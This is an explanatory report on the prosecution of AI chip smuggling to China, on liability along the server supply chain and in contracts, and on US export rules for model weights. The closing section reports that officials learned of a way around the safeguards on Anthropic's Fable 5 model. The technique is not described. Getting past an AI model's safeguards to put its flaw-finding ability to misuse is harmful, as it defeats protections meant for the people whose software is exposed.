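In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million of the money came from China. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026.

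Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a license, so he would have struggled to deny knowing the law. Hao Global had been inactive for years before it started buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina, and it operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of its chips reached China.

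The same investigation led to charges against two other men. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, is charged with conspiring to smuggle. Prosecutors accuse him of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, is charged with conspiring to violate the export control statute. Prosecutors accuse him of telling people who inspected the goods not to mention China, and of helping invent a story to get detained equipment released.

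The Justice Department alleges that four people used a Tampa real estate company, Janford Realtor, as a front to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. Prosecutors say the company never completed a property deal. Two of the four, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, controlled it. A third, Jing Chen, was in the United States on a student visa.

The fourth, Brian Raymond of Alabama, was allegedly one of the suppliers. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Raymond's company received $2 million from Janford. A dealer that sells chips to another US company does not export them, so prosecutors have to connect Raymond to the plan to send them abroad.

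The owners of ALX Solutions, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, also face charges of "knowingly" exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Prosecutors point to the source of ALX's payments. TRT World's *US arrest two Chinese nationals over AI chip exports* reports that ALX sent more than 20 shipments to logistics firms in Malaysia and Singapore but received no money from them. Its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024.

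On June 12, 2026, the same federal court sentenced a Chinese national, probably one of the two, to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The statutory maximum for violating the Export Control Reform Act is 20 years.

In the sixth case, NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026) reported in March that prosecutors had charged a Chinese national and two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle servers through Thailand. The three allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of servers from a California hardware company. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it.

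### Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

In February 2025, Singapore charged two of its citizens and a Chinese national with fraud. Prosecutors allege that the men misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The government identified the suppliers as Dell and Super Micro, and said the servers had gone on to Malaysia. Reuters put the value of the case at $390 million. The court adjourned the case repeatedly in 2025 while investigators waited for information from abroad.

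Singapore's prosecutors have charged fraud on the supplier, so they must prove that the defendants dishonestly made a false statement about the end user. They do not have to prove that any server reached China. The US prosecutors in the Lui case have a harder task because they must prove that the shipments to Malaysia were bound for China. Otherwise, the shipments were lawful.

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, EconoTimes reports. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. At eight GPUs per server, that is 592 GPUs, more than twice the 223 needed to exceed the November 2026 rule's threshold for rented computing power. Taiwanese investigators also searched the homes of six people, according to Tom's Hardware. Super Micro denied that investigators had raided its offices and said it was cooperating. It has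 dismissed several employees after its own investigation.

### Megaspeed and TSMC: investigations without charges

In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, during a Commerce Department investigation of the company, according to Business Today. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. As of early December 2026, neither Megaspeed nor Huang faced public charges.

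Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centers in China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them.

TSMC could be liable because of a component that TechInsights found in Huawei's AI processor. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips of the design Sophgo ordered, and that most had probably gone to Huawei.

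TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC reached no settlement in 2025.

TSMC could defend itself against a charge of supplying Huawei by showing that it did not know Huawei was behind the order, because the foreign direct product rule for Huawei applies only if the foundry knows this. A charge under the controls on advanced chips would be harder to defend against, because TSMC knew that Sophgo was a Chinese company. If the chips were powerful enough to fall under 3A090, sending them to China required a license no matter who had ordered them. TSMC could argue that it had misjudged the chip, but that mistake could only lower a civil penalty, not remove liability.

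### Where in the supply chain the defendants worked

The six federal cases account for all 17 defendants if the total includes Hao Global, the only company among them.

| Investigation | Charges made public | Defendants | Server maker's staff | Dealers, brokers and fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | August 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Janford Realtor | November 2025 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hao Global, Gong and Yuan | December 2025 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
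| Super Micro | March 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Thailand route | March 2026 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Earthmade | October 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **17** | **2** | **15** |

Yuan is the hardest to classify. A Beijing IT company owned the business Yuan ran, but prosecutors accuse Yuan of helping to move and inspect the goods, which is an intermediary's work.

By December 1, 2026, five of the investigations had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, by EconoTimes' count. Hsu, Hao Global and Sun, all intermediaries, admitted guilt.

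Dealers and brokers are easier to convict than anyone else in the chain. Prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful, and relabeling boxes or inventing an end user leaves evidence of that. Most of the defendants also lived in the United States, where agents could arrest them, while Chang has avoided trial by staying in Taiwan.

Companies that rent out computing power have not faced cases because, before the November 2026 rule, a prosecutor could hardly have proved that an operator knew it was unlawful to rent to a Chinese company. Cases under the rule's new threshold can only concern conduct since November 19.

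It is too early to draw conclusions about makers, because civil cases can take years to become public. BIS settled with TE Connectivity about five years after the last shipment in the case, and with Cadence almost five years after Cadence stopped selling to its forbidden customer. A civil case over servers that left the United States in 2025 might not become public until 2030.

### Is a deceived maker a victim?

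Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the accused men deceived the company. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company emphasized that it was not a defendant. An independent review found that the company's current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

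The government's account partly supports this. Super Micro's compliance staff stopped shipments, demanded audits and counted machines. If the charges are true, the conspirators needed thousands of replica servers because those staff were trying to find out where the real ones were.

But the law usually treats a company as knowing what its executives know about their work, and Liaw was a director and senior vice president. The review's conclusion covered only current management, and Liaw had already left. The company could also be criminally liable for its employees' crimes, as Cadence was, unless they acted entirely against its interests. Super Micro would have difficulty arguing that they did, because it received the money for $2.5 billion worth of servers.

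Prosecutors can still decide not to charge a company that cooperates and dismisses the people responsible. That decision does not bind BIS, which can bring a civil case without proving that anyone knew about the violation. According to the Justice Department's announcement, Super Micro never had a license to export the servers to China. If prosecutors are right that the servers were bound for China when Super Micro shipped them, BIS could argue that the company itself exported them there. The maximum civil penalty for the $510 million in alleged diversions from the spring of 2025 would be $1.02 billion.

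Tom's Hardware reports that the company's shareholders have sued it, accusing it of concealing how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

Hsu's supplier in North Carolina has a better defense because it sold chips to a Texas company, and a sale within the United States is not an export. The supplier would be liable only if it knew that a violation had happened or was coming, or otherwise took part in one. A written acknowledgment like Hsu's can help a seller show that it did not know of a violation and help prosecutors show that the buyer did.

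The manufacturers that sold to Lui may or may not have been the exporters. If they delivered the servers to Earthmade in California, Earthmade was the exporter. If a manufacturer itself shipped them to Kuala Lumpur, and they were always meant for China, it exported to China without a license. The false documents would then be a reason for BIS to reduce the penalty or not to bring a case.

### Should Nvidia have noticed?

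Nvidia is not a defendant in any of these cases, but US officials have criticized it for missing red flags, especially in the sales to OBON. They say OBON's order would have needed about 100 megawatts of data center space, which OBON did not have. Engadget notes that all the AI data centers running in Thailand together use only a few hundred megawatts.

The officials' estimate is plausible. At $300,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers. At 10 kilowatts each, they would draw 83 megawatts before cooling.

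Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America" and not a red flag. It added that startups can use servers to raise money and secure data center space. Buyers sometimes order hardware before their buildings are ready. But a red flag only requires the supplier to ask questions, and a startup with a real plan should be able to say where 8,300 servers will go.

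Asking about OBON's capacity might not have been enough. The alleged forgery of leases suggests that someone at Super Micro had already asked, and Nvidia could have received the same documents. BIS did not list missing power and cooling as a red flag for AI chips until May 13, 2025. By then, most of the weeks in which $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China had passed. But older guidance had long told exporters to be suspicious when a product did not suit the buyer's business or the technical level of its country.

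Another question is who should have made inquiries. Nvidia had sold the chips to Super Micro, and OBON was Super Micro's customer. To hold Nvidia liable for what happened afterward, BIS would ordinarily have to show that Nvidia knew about this particular buyer. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that no one had given a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving customers in China. That is a good reason to investigate, but a regional surplus does not prove that Nvidia knew about OBON.

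Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He described the supply chain as too complicated to track. A year earlier, Maruccia reports, an Nvidia spokesman had said that the company's "rigorous" controls covered even secondhand GPU transactions. Tracking more of its chips will make it harder for Nvidia to deny knowing where they went.

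The argument from distance is also weaker for Megaspeed, which was a customer of Nvidia. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that Jensen Huang first met Alice Huang in late 2023 at an Nvidia dinner for new cloud customers. Jensen Huang told senators that he learned of the government's investigation of Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" and first suspected diversion "around 2025". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list in June 2025, after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

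BIS's guidance is to stop sales at that point. Investigators are likely to look more closely at any sales made between the time Huang learned of the investigation and June 2025. An investigation does not prove that a customer is smuggling, but it is a red flag, and BIS would want to know how Nvidia resolved it. Senators also asked how Huang could have missed the ban on Megaspeed. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang said he heard the news "sometime later" and could not recall when.

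The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports Huang's main defense, which was that Nvidia never supplied controlled chips to a buyer if it believed that the buyer was passing them on illegally or planned to. The EAR defines knowledge more broadly than belief, and awareness of a high probability of diversion is enough.

Two days before the Senate hearing, Huang answered questions from House committees behind closed doors. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, afterward accused him of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast complained that Huang repeatedly answered "I do not recall", but that does not meet the criminal test for willful blindness, which requires deliberate steps to avoid the facts. Lawmakers also said that Teter contradicted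 Huang in testimony on December 2 and left them doubting how strictly Nvidia followed the law.

A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Megaspeed investigation is still open, and Nvidia is conducting its own. If either investigation finds that Megaspeed diverted chips, Nvidia's liability for the earlier sales may depend on what its staff learned from the inspections and when.

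## Can a contract move the liability?

Companies in the chip trade often agree in advance who will pay if a sale goes wrong. A server maker can have its buyer sign an indemnity, a promise to cover the server maker's losses. If BIS then fines the server maker $5 million, the server maker pays BIS and claims the $5 million from the buyer. BIS did not sign that contract, so it can still pursue either company, and the server maker owes the fine even if the buyer never reimburses it.

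BIS's *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* lets companies delegate tasks, but says that delegating "does not in and of itself relieve anyone of responsibility". Selling through a subsidiary does not remove liability either. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, reached a $252 million settlement in February 2026 after supplying a listed Chinese customer through a South Korean subsidiary, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026).

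An indemnity is also limited in how much money it can shift. Supply contracts often cap what one side can owe the other at the price of the goods. In the hypothetical sale of 100 servers, that would be $30 million, half the maximum penalty. US courts often refuse to enforce a promise to cover someone's deliberate wrongdoing, and no indemnity can transfer a manager's prison sentence or a company's loss of export privileges. The promise is also worth no more than the buyer can pay. An indemnity from Hao Global, the Houston company with a vacant office and a fake address, would probably have been worth little.

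### When the buyer takes on the license

Section 758.3 contains one exception. The US seller is normally the exporter and must work out whether the sale needs a license, but in a "routed export transaction", where the foreign buyer arranges the shipment through an agent in the United States, the buyer can take over that job.

The buyer must expressly accept responsibility in writing for determining whether the sale needs a license and for obtaining one. A purchase order that only makes the buyer pay for freight is not enough. The agent must hold a power of attorney or other written authorization from the buyer. One document can cover many sales between the same two companies.

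The agent, often a freight forwarder, then becomes the exporter. BIS adopted the rule in 2000 so that a party would be clearly responsible for the license in every transaction. An agent in the United States is also much easier to fine than a buyer abroad. BIS proposed a clearer version in 2014, but the regulation still uses the old term.

The seller keeps several duties. If the buyer or its agent asks, the seller must supply the item's classification number or enough technical detail to work it out. It must also pass on anything it knows that will affect the license decision, so a server maker that has heard about a Chinese tenant must disclose this. The end-use controls and General Prohibition 10 still apply to the seller.

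The exception could matter a great deal in the Malaysian version of the sale. If the operator took responsibility for getting the license and its forwarder in Los Angeles shipped without one, the forwarder would be the exporter and the natural target for a strict liability charge. BIS could still charge the server maker with aiding the violation or with knowingly dealing in the goods. The exception covers exports from the United States, so it would not help a server maker that ships from a factory in Taiwan.

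### What the clauses prove later

Most contracts leave the seller responsible for the license and try to give it information and a way to exit the deal. These clauses can matter more as evidence of what the seller knew than as a source of compensation.

An end-use certificate shows that the seller asked who would use the goods, and it records the buyer's answer. It helps a seller whose other records agree with it. A customer's written assurance did not protect Cadence, whose staff had reason to doubt it. The certificate is more dangerous for a buyer that lies, because it is written evidence of the false statement.

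In a warranty, the buyer promises that a fact is true, for example that no company headquartered in China owns the buyer or rents its machines. If the fact is false, the seller can usually claim damages without proving that the buyer lied. A general promise to "comply with all export laws" contains no information about who rents the machines, so it cannot replace the customer checks that a seller of AI chips must now ask about. If a buyer strikes out a specific warranty, that is a red flag for the seller.

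Audit rights let the seller inspect the buyer's site or records. A clean inspection is good evidence that the seller lacked knowledge. If the seller had a warning but never inspected, BIS could argue that the seller avoided the facts. A refused inspection is also a warning, as it was for Nvidia at Megaspeed. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia's staff found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia, and that the inspections Megaspeed seemed to resist were of equipment still in boxes.

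Inspections also depend on the honesty of the people who arrange them. In the Taiwanese case over servers with B300 chips, prosecutors say staff had to visit the site of any customer buying more than eight servers, according to 24 Kanal's *Працівник Nvidia та 8 його спільників контрабандою постачали передові ШІ-сервери до Китаю*. The defendants allegedly got around the checks with a shell company in Japan, fake websites and forged documents. Prosecutors accuse one of the nine defendants, an Nvidia manager, of approving the release of the chips.

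For companies that rent out computing power, Alvarez & Marsal recommend contracts that let them refuse or end service, audit customers and demand usage reports. A right to end service matters most when an operator suspects a customer but cannot prove it, because cutting off a customer that turns out to be innocent could otherwise be a breach of contract. But the right also removes the operator's commercial excuse for continuing service, which makes inaction look worse if BIS investigates.

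Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A landlord that provides only the building and power can shut off a tenant's machines by ending the contract, but it does not decide where the tenant takes them.

### Nvidia's terms in 2026

Besides asking for promises, Nvidia had told data center customers by November 2026 that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. The limit applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Sales staff passed it on, apparently without any official document. Mint, citing CNBC, describes the limit as a refusal to sell to customers that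 rent more than 50 percent of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

Those two versions differ because a customer's share of revenue may not match its share of the GPUs. An unwritten term is hard for a buyer to check and hard for Nvidia to enforce in court, but Nvidia doesn't need a court as long as it can refuse the buyer's next order.

The figure in Nvidia's limit resembles BIS's 50 percent test under section 744.23. Nvidia began applying its limit before BIS published the test on November 16, so BIS might cite the limit as a sign that the industry already understood the word "for" in this way. That would be weak evidence about a sale in 2024.

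Keeping to Nvidia's limit does not satisfy the November 2026 rule. A data center that rents 4,500 of its 10,000 H100s to one Chinese company stays under the 50 percent limit, but the tenant has 71,244,000 TPP, almost six times the rule's threshold. A seller that asks about the Chinese share and is told it is 45 percent therefore knows the fact that makes a license necessary.

Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, citing CNBC, reports that after BIS announced the rule, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told "neoclouds", firms that specialize in renting out GPUs, to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. This demand is much stricter than the rule, which still allows some smaller rentals to Chinese companies without a license.

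On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. Nvidia had already made the software a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

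According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, customers install the software on their servers, and it sends basic information about the hardware to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages. It is not a GPS device in the chip, and it cannot switch the chip off remotely. It can help an honest operator show BIS that its GPUs are still in Osaka. A boxed server sends no data, but a seller that expected 800 GPUs to appear and sees 300 has good reason to ask about the rest. A GPU's location also doesn't show who is renting it, so Nvidia is asking cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies will not use the chips remotely, according to World Journal's account of CNBC's reporting.

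Congress may turn some of these terms into law. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard. If it became law, Nvidia could no longer waive tracking for a valued customer.

Buyers bear much of the cost when a supplier decides not to deliver. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Dell and Super Micro told clients in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia was not allowing delivery of their servers. A contract will usually excuse a seller that cannot get a license. A buyer with a US parent can still receive chips without a license, so it would have a better claim for late delivery. That claim would be against Dell or Super Micro, because the buyer has no contract with Nvidia.

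### A clause that the law requires

The European Union has made one such clause compulsory. Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main trade sanctions law against Russia, requires exporters of certain goods to have their foreign buyers promise not to re-export them to Russia. The goods include aircraft parts, firearms and "common high priority items", which include processors and other integrated circuits. The European Commission (2024) advises exporters not to sell to a buyer that refuses the clause.

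In the Commission's model text, the buyer agrees not to send the goods to Russia "directly or indirectly" and to use its best efforts to stop resellers from doing so. Kyocera's version for its ceramics business in Germany also requires the buyer to monitor companies further down the chain. Any violation is a material breach of the contract.

The clause must set consequences for a breach. Clifford Chance (2024) lists termination and a financial penalty as the Commission's examples, while Baker Tilly reads the guidance as calling for both, with a penalty large enough to deter the buyer. But courts in some countries will not enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the seller's interest in having the promise kept.

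Sales to partner countries do not need the clause. As of June 2024 those countries included the United States, Japan and South Korea, according to Thomson Reuters. A German company selling processors to the operator in Japan would not need the clause, but would need it for the same sale to Malaysia.

An exporter that leaves out the clause breaks EU law even if the goods never reach Russia. If a Malaysian buyer sends them there, it breaks its contract but not the regulation. The EU uses the contract to reach companies that its law does not cover. The United States claims direct authority over the Malaysian buyer, so under the November 2026 rule a seller only has to notify the buyer of the law.

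The EU's method depends on the exporter to enforce the promise, which is its weak point. A company may not want to sue a good customer, or to publicize that its goods reached the Russian army. Article 12g partly deals with this by requiring an exporter that learns of a breach to tell its national authority. Article 12g has no counterpart for AI chips bound for China.

### What shareholders and partners have claimed

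Shareholders have sued companies after diversion cases over what the companies told them about their sales. In a US securities fraud case, shareholders must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, and that they lost money as a result.

The disk drive maker Seagate paid BIS $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei of more than $1.1 billion worth of drives. Shareholders claimed that Seagate had concealed unlawful sales, and it settled for $175 million while denying wrongdoing. CNA's *Seagate reaches US$175 million settlement of shareholder claims* reports that Seagate expected its insurers to pay about $70 million of that. A federal judge has given the settlement final approval, with more than $44 million set aside for lawyers (McLoone 2026, *Seagate Investors Get Final OK For $175M Deal*).

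Super Micro's shares fell 33 percent on March 20, 2026, the day after prosecutors announced charges against its co-founder, and the company lost about $6.1 billion of market value. The Standard's *Super Micro sued by shareholders over China-related criminal case against co-founder, others* (2026) reports that shareholders sued within a week, accusing the company of hiding weaknesses in its export compliance. By May there were three related class actions.

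In one complaint, Supermicro shareholders allege that there was "no way" Cenly Chen, its former chief growth officer, did not know about the illicit sales (Morales, 2026, *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive's wife knew*). Chen is married to Jay Puri, an outgoing Nvidia vice president. Neither her job nor her marriage proves that she knew, and prosecutors have not charged her.

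Another shareholder brought a derivative suit in October, according to *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026). In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors and officers on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. If the suit succeeds, the people who ran Super Micro, or their insurers, could bear some of the cost of a fine.

A shareholder sued Nvidia on November 9, 2026. According to Anews' *Nvidia faces shareholder lawsuit over CEOs ties to suspected Chinese operative* (2026), the complaint attacks Nvidia's statement that a review had found no evidence of diversion, and Jensen Huang's description of the company's dealings with Megaspeed as "normal". The plaintiff says both were misleading because investors did not know of his personal relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia could lose this case without having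 violated the EAR, and it could win even if Megaspeed smuggled chips, provided its statements were honest when made.

Business partners seem to have preferred to end the relationship rather than sue, as Nvidia and the landlord did with Megaspeed. A seller that sues a customer for diversion has to hand over its emails about that customer, which BIS and the seller's shareholders would want to see.

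### Who pays if the operator lied

Suppose the operator in the hypothetical sale signed a certificate, a warranty and an indemnity, and lied about its tenants or its owners.

In the Malaysian version, the operator claimed to have a US parent, so the server maker shipped without a license and is strictly liable. If BIS settles for $2 million, the server maker pays, then claims that sum and its legal costs from the operator. A contract that sends disputes to arbitration would help, because Malaysia, like most countries, has agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards. BIS would struggle to collect a fine there, so the server maker might recover money that the US government could not. But the operator may be bankrupt by then, especially if BIS has put it on the Entity List, so a deposit or bank guarantee taken before shipment is safer than a promise to pay afterward.

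In the Japanese version, the operator concealed the Chinese company's subsidiary. A server maker that did its checks and was deceived has no fine to pass on, but it can still claim its legal costs. If BIS fines the operator, the operator could not recover the fine from the server maker, and a court would be unlikely to make the reseller pay it if the operator and reseller had both taken part in the deception.

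Nvidia has no contract with the operator in either country, so if Nvidia suffers a loss, it has to claim from the server maker under their supply agreement. The server maker has to claim from the operator. If the operator can't pay, the server maker bears Nvidia's loss as well as its own.

The operator's best defense against all these claims would be an email showing that someone at the server maker knew the truth. The operator could then argue that the server maker never relied on the certificate and should pay the fine itself. BIS could also use the email to seek a higher penalty against the server maker.

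## Who is liable when the restricted thing is a model?

The US export control list no longer covers the weights of AI models. BIS added an entry for them in January 2025, never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026. A company that supplies a model can still break US export law, but mostly by violating rules that BIS wrote with other goods in mind.

### The life of classification 4E091

Entry 4E091 was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2025) limited it to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and a dual-use model has both military and civilian uses. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations such as additions). Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the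 total.

The 800 H100s in the hypothetical sale would need four years of running nonstop at full speed to perform that many operations. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

A supplier of covered weights would have needed a license to send them to any country. BIS intended to approve most applications for a short list of close partners, such as Japan and Germany, and to refuse most others. The control would also have applied to foreign developers that trained on American chips, so a lab in Toronto would have needed a BIS license to send covered weights to a customer in Brazil.

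Cloud companies risked liability too. BIS warned that a provider might be aiding and abetting a violation if it helped a customer from outside the partner countries train a covered model, and the customer then exported the weights without a license. BIS expected the provider to ask about the customer's plans first.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed US diplomacy, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). But 4E091 stayed in the regulations, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July 2026 that the Commerce Department could revive it without notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded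 in May that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091 and, Holland & Knight reports, the provision on weights trained abroad.

Removing that provision matters to people who use Chinese models. Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model on smuggled Nvidia servers and licenses the weights to a company in Bangkok. General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in the servers while knowing they were smuggled. But the weights are a different item, and training on American chips no longer brings a model's weights under the EAR, so the Bangkok company probably commits no violation by running the model.

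### Which rules still apply to model suppliers

The EAR also cover American technology and software that no list entry names, a category known as EAR99. Unpublished weights probably fall into this category. A supplier can send EAR99 items to most buyers in China without a license, but not for every purpose.

The main limits on what an item may be used for are the "catch-all" controls, which apply to any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the supplier knows that the recipient will use it for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries. For example, a US developer that supplies a small translation model to a Chinese contractor needs an export license if it knows that the contractor will translate intercepted messages for the army's intelligence service, but not if it has good reason to think the contractor translates product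 manuals.

These controls can also apply to companies that help train a model. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip seller or data center operator may need a license if it knows that the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence. Above its computing threshold, the November 2026 rule applies regardless of how the model will be used, so it covers even a model for a Chinese bank.

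The policy statement also covers people who supply only their work. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a "US person" needs a license to support certain weapons and military-intelligence activities abroad, even if no American item is involved. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer in Singapore who speeds up a training run for a Chinese lab could violate this rule if the engineer knows the model is for military intelligence, even if the lab wrote all the software.

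A chip license can also restrict models. BIS's January 2026 policy on older chips bound for China requires nine certifications, according to the National Law Review. One requires cloud companies that receive the chips to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. If a cloud company signs this commitment while planning to transfer the weights, BIS could charge it with making a false statement.

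An American company can also export without sending anything abroad. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, defines a "deemed export" as disclosing controlled technology or source code in the United States to someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. This can happen through an email or a factory tour. A US AI developer that designs its own chips therefore has to control its foreign engineers' access to the chip designs. It can generally let the same engineers work on its models, because no list entry covers weights.

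### When a developer hands over the weights

An American developer is strictly liable if it emails its unpublished model weights without a license to Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer on the Entity List, because Zhipu's listing requires a license for everything subject to the EAR. If Zhipu asked for the weights knowing that the export needed a license, it solicited a violation. If Zhipu then sends a copy to a company in Bangkok, that is a reexport, and the company violates General Prohibition 10 if it runs the model knowing how the weights reached it.

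The rules are very different for a Chinese company that is not listed. An American developer could license its best model's weights to a Chinese retailer without a BIS export license, as long as it knew of no forbidden use and BIS had not told it that it needed one. The retailer could not buy even one H100 without an export license. Few American developers are likely to try this, because the weights are their most valuable asset and BIS can stop the deal with a letter.

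The maximum penalty is hard to predict because it depends on the value of the transaction. A developer that unlawfully licensed its weights for $50 million could owe $100 million. If an employee gave the weights away, BIS might argue that they were worth what they had cost to train. The developer would reply that the transaction had no value, so only the much smaller flat maximum applied.

Although a developer can be liable for sending a model directly to a restricted party such as Zhipu, neither company commits an export violation if the developer posts the same file on a public website and Zhipu downloads it. The EAR exclude "published" technology and software, meaning anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on.

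This result is defensible because a license requirement for China would achieve little once anyone could download the weights. To prevent the download, BIS would have to control publication, which would invite a free-speech challenge like those encryption researchers brought in the 1990s. 4E091 reflected the same limit by exempting any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so each more powerful open release would have raised the threshold.

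The exclusion covers a large part of the market. Leading Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, and the National Law Review reports that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. But whether weights count as published depends partly on their license. If a developer posts its weights but forbids users to pass them to Chinese companies, it has restricted further distribution, and BIS could argue that the weights are not published and are therefore subject to the EAR.

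### Online access and the June 2026 order

Most customers of the leading American developers never receive model weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, often automatically through an application programming interface (API), and get answers back. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated such remote use as outside the EAR. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position in an "is informed" letter to Anthropic.

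Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards to stop users from using it for this. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

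In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and withdrew the whole order on June 30. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments.

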